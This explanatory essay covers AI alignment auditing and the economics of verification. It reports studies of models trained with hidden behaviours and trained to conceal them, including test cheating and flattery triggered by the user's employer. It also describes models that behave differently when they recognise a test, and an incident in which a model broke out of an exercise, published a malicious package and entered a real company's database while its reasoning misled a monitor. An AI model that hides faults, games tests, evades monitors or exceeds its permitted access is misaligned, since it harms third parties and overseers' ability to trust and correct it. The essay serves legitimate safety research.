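The researchers planted each behaviour in four models. They trained two on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other two on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

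At first, the models often confessed when asked. The researchers collected prompts that produced confessions and trained the models to answer them without revealing anything. For half of the models, the training also penalised the original confessions, which made those models more secretive.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. In each run, it questioned one model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

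| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator sends messages and sets general instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many openings, which the target continues as plain text instead of chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The helper supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
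| Petri transcripts | The investigator reads test conversations prepared by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Software shifts the target's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

### Why some tools helped and others didn't

Without the helper model, the three best tools made little difference, and success rates were 34.5–35.0%. The investigator often failed to use them well. In two-thirds of the runs where it had text completion but no helper, it never used the tool.

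Some hidden behaviours were easy to find with the right tool. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, much like a backdoor with a trigger. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, but when the investigator had the models write the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

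Other tools misled the investigator. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have. Investigators who read the Petri transcripts, which came from a standard set of scenarios mostly about sabotage, spent less time exploring for themselves. The transcripts did help with behaviour that takes several messages to appear. With them, the investigator recognised deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it recognised the concern about animals in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them.

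Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with some models, but none matched the best conversational tools. The investigator also sometimes failed to use good evidence. For example, with models that cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code, one internal tool pointed to the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding.

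### How the training method changed the result

Text completion with a helper found the hidden behaviour in 82.6–86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents. The overall rate was 58.0% and the four groups of models were the same size, so it must have found the behaviour in only about 31% of runs on models that had learned from conversations.

The hardest group of models to audit had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate for this group was 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which training method best imitates how a frontier model would acquire a hidden fault, so the overall average of 58.0% is a poor guide to what an audit of such a model would find.

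The scoring is also lenient in one respect, because the investigator gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. AuditBench therefore doesn't provide a false positive rate. A developer auditing a real model has no answer key and would have to follow up every guess. The investigator also knew that there was something to find, which a developer wouldn't know in a real audit.

A rough calculation shows how much reassurance a clean audit gives. Suppose a fraction *p* of models have a serious hidden tendency, and an audit finds it with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has the tendency anyway is

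*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 10%, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 4.5% when *d* is 58%, but only to about 8% when *d* is 22%.

### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A tendency that developed over a long training run may be spread more widely and leave no such trace.

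The planted behaviours may also be harder to find than accidental ones. The researchers trained these models not to confess, whereas a developer who accidentally teaches a model to flatter people has no reason to teach it to hide the flattery. Several of the planted behaviours are also mild. Real models may hide their faults as well as these did, but so far the best-documented failures, including those described below, involved no attempt at concealment.

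A stronger investigator would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, especially at using tools without a helper. Sheshadri and colleagues note that helpers may be less useful as agents become more capable. The 58.0% is best read as the result for a small 2025 model, not as a limit on what audits can find. Later work with Petri doesn't give a comparable figure, because it measures how models behave in chosen scenarios, not how often an auditor discovers an unknown fault. For example, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests harder to recognise.

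### Models that recognise a test

An audit assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 from tests involving blackmail and attempted murder. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2025), the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a later model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers.

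Auditors can't rely on models to mention that they have recognised a test. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model recognised tests at a significant rate and didn't always put this into words. Newer audits therefore also examine the model's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for examining this activity reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge scored each one. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked recognition of the test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

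But as Cheema points out, this figure doesn't show how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this effect directly by giving two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the constitution asks Claude to avoid this sort of inconsistency, and an auditor who used only the version with the line would have found Fable 5.2 cheating about a fifth as often as it did without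 the line.

An obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied Petri with instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. In tests for reward hacking, the average score on their measure of how hard it is to tell an audit from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. The less realistic tests may therefore not have missed much reward hacking in those models, although the improved tests were still far from perfect imitations of real use.

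Test recognition weakens good results more than bad ones. If a model cheats in an audit, the auditor has found something to investigate. If it behaves well, it may have done so because it recognised the test, and that possibility lowers *d* in the formula above by an unknown amount.

### What an incident revealed about Mythos 5

The June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly behind one earlier Claude model and ahead of all the others. It also warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal.

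Anthropic later discovered that Mythos 5 had broken into a real security company's database during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional company's computer and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter the security company's database.

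Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covered this case and two others. The company initially saw the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment in September, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their stated beliefs.

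The investigators had replayed the transcripts with changes to see which ones altered the model's behaviour:

- They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described what it saw as real in only about 1% of its actions.
- They added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the attack. It then acknowledged this possibility much more often, but went ahead about as often as before.
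- They stated outright that the target was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.
- They reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier.

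Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had read the evidence in a way that favoured continuing. A similar incident with Opus 4.7 had a different cause. That model recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, but an explicit statement that access was prohibited stopped the attack in every replay. A developer who had seen only the two transcripts might have tried to fix both models in the same way.

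These experiments have limits. Small changes in wording affected the models' answers, and language models did much of the grading. The replays also began partway through an attack, so earlier bad behaviour may have influenced what followed.

### Why the earlier audit missed it

The earlier audit missed a tendency that was easy to produce once somebody thought of the right situation. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. After the incidents, it simulated an exercise like this, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

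The exact rates are less certain. In every harmful run, the model had concluded, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake, and the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the comparison suggests that the newer models are less likely to act this way.

Even finding the incidents took Anthropic several attempts. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, it found transcripts that the search had missed, one of which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

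The investigation also showed that a model's explanation of its own conduct can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Another monitor, which Anthropic had built since the incidents to block escapes from test environments, caught the behaviour reliably.

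In the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty from the incidents. Investigating an incident can provide stronger evidence than a test, because the situation was real and the investigators know what to look for, but it begins only after something has gone wrong.

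### What training records add to an audit

An auditor with only the finished model can measure a tendency but is unlikely to learn where it came from. Anthropic could go further with Mythos 5 because it had kept records and intermediate versions from *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores.

The training transcripts contained a possible source. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training attempts, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the website or application was only simulated. Many of these attempts involved faulty tasks with no working solution. But the behaviour became less common during training, so the training doesn't seem to have rewarded it overall.

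Checkpoints helped show when Opus 5's tendency toward biased reasoning changed. Anthropic scored this tendency from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, and the average fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to about 1.7 near the end.

The most informative evidence came from two versions of Mythos 5 trained from the same checkpoint. One trained on a wider range of tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded giving up.

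| Version of Mythos 5 | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, partway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
| Final model | 4.1 |
| Version trained with more tasks about limits | 2.8 |

The records also led back to a decision Anthropic made before the release. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and one without them, and it released the second, which employees found more usable and which had done only slightly worse in the alignment tests. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. Talking to the finished model could not have revealed that a safer alternative existed.

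Even with all these records, Anthropic found no single root cause. Milder biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of training attempts for all five models it examined, and for some models the rate had little connection with behaviour in later tests. The records helped explain a known problem, but would probably not have been enough to predict it.

Anthropic now treats evidence from training and evidence from alignment tests separately. Its April report on an earlier model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), includes checks on the training tasks and data. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) separately considers whether the training process could have produced severe hidden misalignment and what the alignment tests show. This makes sense because each kind of evidence can cover a gap in the other. For instance, if a developer trained a model on the same scenarios an auditor uses, the model might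 pass the audit without behaving any better elsewhere. A training record could reveal the overlap even if the audit results looked perfect.

Outsiders rarely see such records. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, so it can check the company's account of the incidents. If Anthropic had published hashes of its training logs during the run, METR could also confirm that nobody had changed the logs afterwards.

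## When is each approach worth its cost?

Checking is worthwhile when faults are common or harmful enough to justify the resources it takes and the false alarms it causes. Signing or marking things at creation takes few resources per item, but can take the maker a lot to set up. Recipients can infer much from a missing signature only when nearly every honest maker signs.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

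W. Edwards Deming, who told manufacturers to stop depending on inspection, also worked out when inspection pays. In *Out of the Crisis*, Deming supposes that a fraction *p* of incoming parts is faulty, that checking one part costs *k*₁, and that a faulty part that gets through costs *k*₂. Skipping the check then costs *p·k*₂ per part on average, which gives the rule:

- If *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂, check everything.
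- If *p* is less than *k*₁/*k*₂, check nothing.

Checking only some of the parts never costs less than the cheaper of checking all or checking none, because a check that is worth its price for one part is worth it for every other part equally likely to be faulty.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents, replacing a bad circuit in a finished set cost $30, and about 1.5 circuits in 10,000 were bad. Testing would have broken even if 1 circuit in 100 were bad, so the company was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit. With 60 circuits in a set, this came to nearly 10% of the manufacturing cost. In a bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and one transaction in 1,000 contained an error. The break-even point was 1 error in 2,000 transactions, so the bank should have checked every transaction.

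The rule assumes that the buyer is dealing with one kind of part, has replacements available, and tests the finished product before it leaves the factory. It also assumes that a faulty part always makes the product fail that test, that a good part never does, and that the supplier's process is stable. Deming warns against skipping checks out of ignorance, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) adds that a company must still inspect often enough to know that the process is under control. Papadakis analysed several manufacturing examples and found that the rule worked well, but in some of them the process never became good enough to stop checking everything.

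If quality swings unpredictably, Deming recommends rules devised by Joyce Orsini. The buyer should check everything if a missed fault costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, the buyer should check 200 items from each batch, and the rest only if any of those 200 are faulty.

Some of these assumptions fail for media and AI models. A newsroom may never find out that it published a fake, so it has to guess the average harm, *k*₂. Forgers, unlike faulty circuits, also respond to the policy. If an agency stopped checking because fakes were rare, forgers who noticed would send it more. The rule also needs a price for every fault, and Deming refused to use cost-benefit analysis to design any product that could injure or kill people. His refusal is a good reason not to rely on this formula alone when deciding whether to test a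 model for dangerous abilities.

### Allowing for a test that makes mistakes

Deming's simple rule treats the check as perfect. Suppose instead that it catches a share *d* of the faults, wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound items, and that each false alarm costs *k*₃, mostly in staff time. Checking then pays if

*p·d·k*₂ > *k*₁ + (1 − *p*)·*f·k*₃

The left side is the average loss the check prevents per item. The right side is the price of the check plus the average cost of its false alarms.

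Suppose, using invented numbers, that one picture in 1,000 is fake, a check costs 1 cent, a published fake costs $100, the false positive rate is 1% and a false alarm costs $5. Checks and false alarms then cost about 6 cents per picture, so a detector is worth using if it catches more than about 60% of fakes. Catching 90% would prevent 9 cents of loss per picture, while catching 50% would prevent only 5 cents.

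False alarms account for 5 of the 6 cents. Making the scan free would lower the break-even detection rate only to 50%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would lower it to 15%. The best general AI model in Yu and colleagues' test of images from the internet caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. With the other numbers unchanged, that model would be worth using only if more than about one picture in 670 were fake.

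Editors could reserve the detector that catches 90% of fakes for pictures they already doubt. If perhaps 1% of those pictures are fake, the detector would prevent 90 cents of loss per picture checked, at the same cost of 6 cents.

Deming estimated that a person checking transactions finds only half to two-thirds of the errors. If the checker finds half, checking a transaction costs the bank 25 cents and prevents 25 cents of loss, so it only breaks even. For critical work, Deming preferred to have two people do the same calculation separately and a machine compare the results.

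### What the tools cost

Three detection companies publish their prices, AI or Not in *AI Detection Pricing*, Sightengine in *Simple, transparent pricing* and Reality Defender in a cloud marketplace listing. SSL.com's *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document* describes a free signing certificate. Cloudflare rents out image storage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives rough estimates, "with very high uncertainty", of what outside audits of leading AI companies might cost at four levels of assurance.

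| What the buyer gets | Price | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Image checks, AI or Not | $100 a month for 6,600 | 1.5 cents |
| Scans of images, video, audio or text, Reality Defender | $10,800 a year for 36,000, or $25,500 for 120,000 | 30 or 21 cents |
| Operations, Sightengine | $29 a month for 10,000 | 0.3 cents, but one check may use several |
| Level 1 C2PA certificate, SSL.com | Free for approved products | None for the first year |
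| Image storage, Cloudflare | $5 a month for 100,000 images | 0.06 cents per image per year |
| Audit at the lowest level | $300,000–600,000 | One audit |
| Audit at the second level | $1 million or more | One audit |
| Audit at the top two levels | Several million dollars | One year |

Whether checking is worth its cost can depend on the detector. In the illustration above, replacing the 1-cent check with a 30-cent scan would make checking not worth its cost, even if the scan caught every fake. The German broadcaster DW receives about 140,000 agency pictures a day, and scanning them all at 1.5 cents each would cost about $2,100 a day. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of real pictures and each false alarm cost $5 to review, those reviews would cost another $7,000 a day.

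Storage costs very little. At Cloudflare's price, keeping an image for thirty years in case a court needs it would cost less than 2 cents.

The free certificate doesn't cover most of the expense of signing. DigiCert (2026), which also sells certificates, says the basic software is free, but a product must first complete C2PA's conformance programme, including its legal paperwork. SSL.com's free tier excludes level 2 certificates and certificates for individual devices. The company's product page lists 2,500 free time-stamps a year, while its chief executive, Grove, says up to 10,000 in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*. With 2,500, a newsroom that time-stamped 50 pictures a day would run out in 50 days.

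These costs are mostly fixed, so they burden small makers most. If approval cost $50,000 (an invented figure), a company would pay half a cent per picture if its product signed 10 million pictures, but 50 cents if it signed 100,000. Grove makes a similar argument for free certificates, though SSL.com also benefits if more products need certificates.

The extra computing needed to build trust into an AI model at creation ranges from small to prohibitive. Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data can take less than 1% of the computing needed for training, while producing a mathematical proof of a training step can take thousands of times as much computing as the step itself.

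The extended formula also roughly shows when an audit pays for itself. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault, and a $1 million audit would find that fault 58% of the time, the best success rate in AuditBench. Ignoring false alarms, the audit pays for itself if the fault would cost more than about $17 million. At the 22% average success rate for the hardest group of models, the fault would have to cost more than about $45 million. Those rates come from a small automated investigator, so a real audit could do better or worse. An audit also prevents a loss only if the company acts on what it finds.

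A developer that releases a few models a year also can't estimate *p* the way a factory can. Orsini's sampling rule doesn't help, because there aren't 200 similar models to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the lowest level of audit as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

### When a missing signature means something

As described earlier, an unsigned item becomes more suspicious as more honest makers sign theirs. Let *p* be the share of items that are fake and *s* the share of genuine items that carry a signature. If no fake carries one, the chance that an unsigned item is fake is

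*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*))

If *p* is 1%, signing half of all genuine items raises this chance only to about 2%. Most of the increase comes when few genuine items remain unsigned.

A leaked signing key makes a valid signature weaker evidence that content is authentic, and a missing signature weaker evidence that it is fake. The table compares a case where forgers can't sign anything with one where they use a leaked key to sign half of their fakes.

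| Share of genuine items signed | Unsigned item is fake, no key leaked | Unsigned item is fake, key leaked | Signed item is fake, key leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 50% | 34% | 0.5% |

At 50% coverage, the leak makes signatures useless, because signed and unsigned items are equally likely to be fake. At 99% coverage, a signature still halves the chance that an item is fake, but no longer guarantees that the item is genuine.

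Revoking the leaked key would also invalidate the signatures on genuine pictures, as happened with Nikon's cameras. Suppose the key belonged to a range of cameras that took 20% of all genuine pictures. Revoking it would lower the share of genuine pictures with a valid signature from 99% to 79%, and the chance that an unsigned picture is fake would drop from 50% to about 5%. If each camera has its own key, a single leak does far less damage, but a photographer's pictures are easier to link.

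Coverage only has to be high among the items the recipient is judging, such as pictures from one agency's contributors. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) similarly suggests starting with content whose authenticity matters most, such as official announcements, election information and court evidence, and accepting that the rest of the internet will remain noisy.

### Who pays and who benefits

Makers bear most of the cost of signing and marking, while much of the benefit goes to viewers, platforms and people whose genuine recordings would otherwise be doubted. The imbalance is worse when few cameras sign their recordings, because a missing signature is then almost no evidence of fakery. The first camera maker to add signatures pays the full set-up cost at this stage, and its competitors benefit later without having contributed.

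Some makers can recover the cost of adding a record of origin to their work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that any credible record of origin that makes verification cheaper will command a higher price. A buyer won't spend $20 to verify a report worth $15 to them, but the check becomes worthwhile if a signed record cuts its cost to $5. This probably works better for a news agency selling to newsrooms than for someone who posts a video for free, which is one reason for laws that make AI companies mark their output. Even then, viewers benefit only if platforms show the marks, and in one recent test platforms labelled only 61% of the AI-generated files.

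Each recipient pays to run a detector. If 50 newsrooms each scan the same picture at 1.5 cents, they spend 75 cents in total, whereas they could all check one signature for almost nothing. Detectors also need regular updates to keep up with new generators, as *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) notes. If each new generation of forgery tools cut a detector's catch rate by a tenth, the 90% detector in the illustration would stop being worth using after four generations.

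*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that "detection decays and provenance compounds", and that the lasting solution is therefore to sign content at capture and have platforms preserve the signatures. The argument about costs is sound, but signatures also need upkeep because certificates expire and algorithms weaken. Even if signing succeeds, someone will have to keep paying for detectors to handle what *VendorBench-100* (2026) describes as an enormous volume of unmarked content already in circulation.

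### Rules before harm and liability after it

Lawmakers face a related choice about dangerous activities. They can require precautions in advance or let victims sue after an accident. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), an economic analysis, identifies four factors that determine which works better.

| Factor | Liability works better if | Regulation works better if |
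|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company understands the risk best | The regulator understands it best |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed the company's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can trace the harm to its source | The harm is hard to trace or spread over many people |
| Administrative costs | Harm is rare, so few cases arise | Lawsuits would cost more than routine supervision |

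A regulator could require either creation-time assurance or detection before a product's release, so choosing between regulation and liability isn't the same as choosing between those two approaches. But the fourth factor, administrative cost, resembles Deming's problem. Regulation, like routine inspection, costs money whether or not anything goes wrong. Liability costs arise only after harm, but they can be high. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) reports estimates that legal and other administrative costs equal or exceed the amount victims receive.

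In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell shows how the second and third factors weaken a company's incentives. A company facing only liability chooses its spending on safety, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *P*(*x*)·*q*·min(*h*, *y*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance of a lawsuit if one happens, *h* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of *h* and *y*, because a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, but the company has $1 billion and a 50% chance of avoiding a lawsuit, it expects to pay only $500 million. It will therefore spend on safety as if the harm were one-twentieth of its true size.

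Regulation avoids this problem, but in the model the regulator knows only the average risk, not each company's own, so it must set one standard for all. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Regulation and liability together usually do better than either alone. The regulator can set a lower minimum than it otherwise would, because the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier companies to do more. However, liability alone is best if companies would always face a lawsuit and could always pay, and adding liability to regulation achieves nothing if they are very unlikely to pay.

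Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But the worst harms could exceed any company's assets, and victims may struggle to trace a fake video or a backdoored model to its source, which favours regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers lawsuits reasonably well suited to some of the harms AI will cause, but weakest at governing the development of frontier models. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) instead stresses that rules written in advance can't anticipate every harm that emerges once people use a system.

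Records made at creation can make liability work better. A watermark or signed training record that lets investigators identify the responsible company raises *q*. Such records also matter under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. As Shavell notes, a court applying that rule must establish how much care the company took, while under strict liability it needs to observe only the harm. A developer that kept signed records of its data checks and safety tests could show a court what it did, if the court had reason to believe the records were true when signed.
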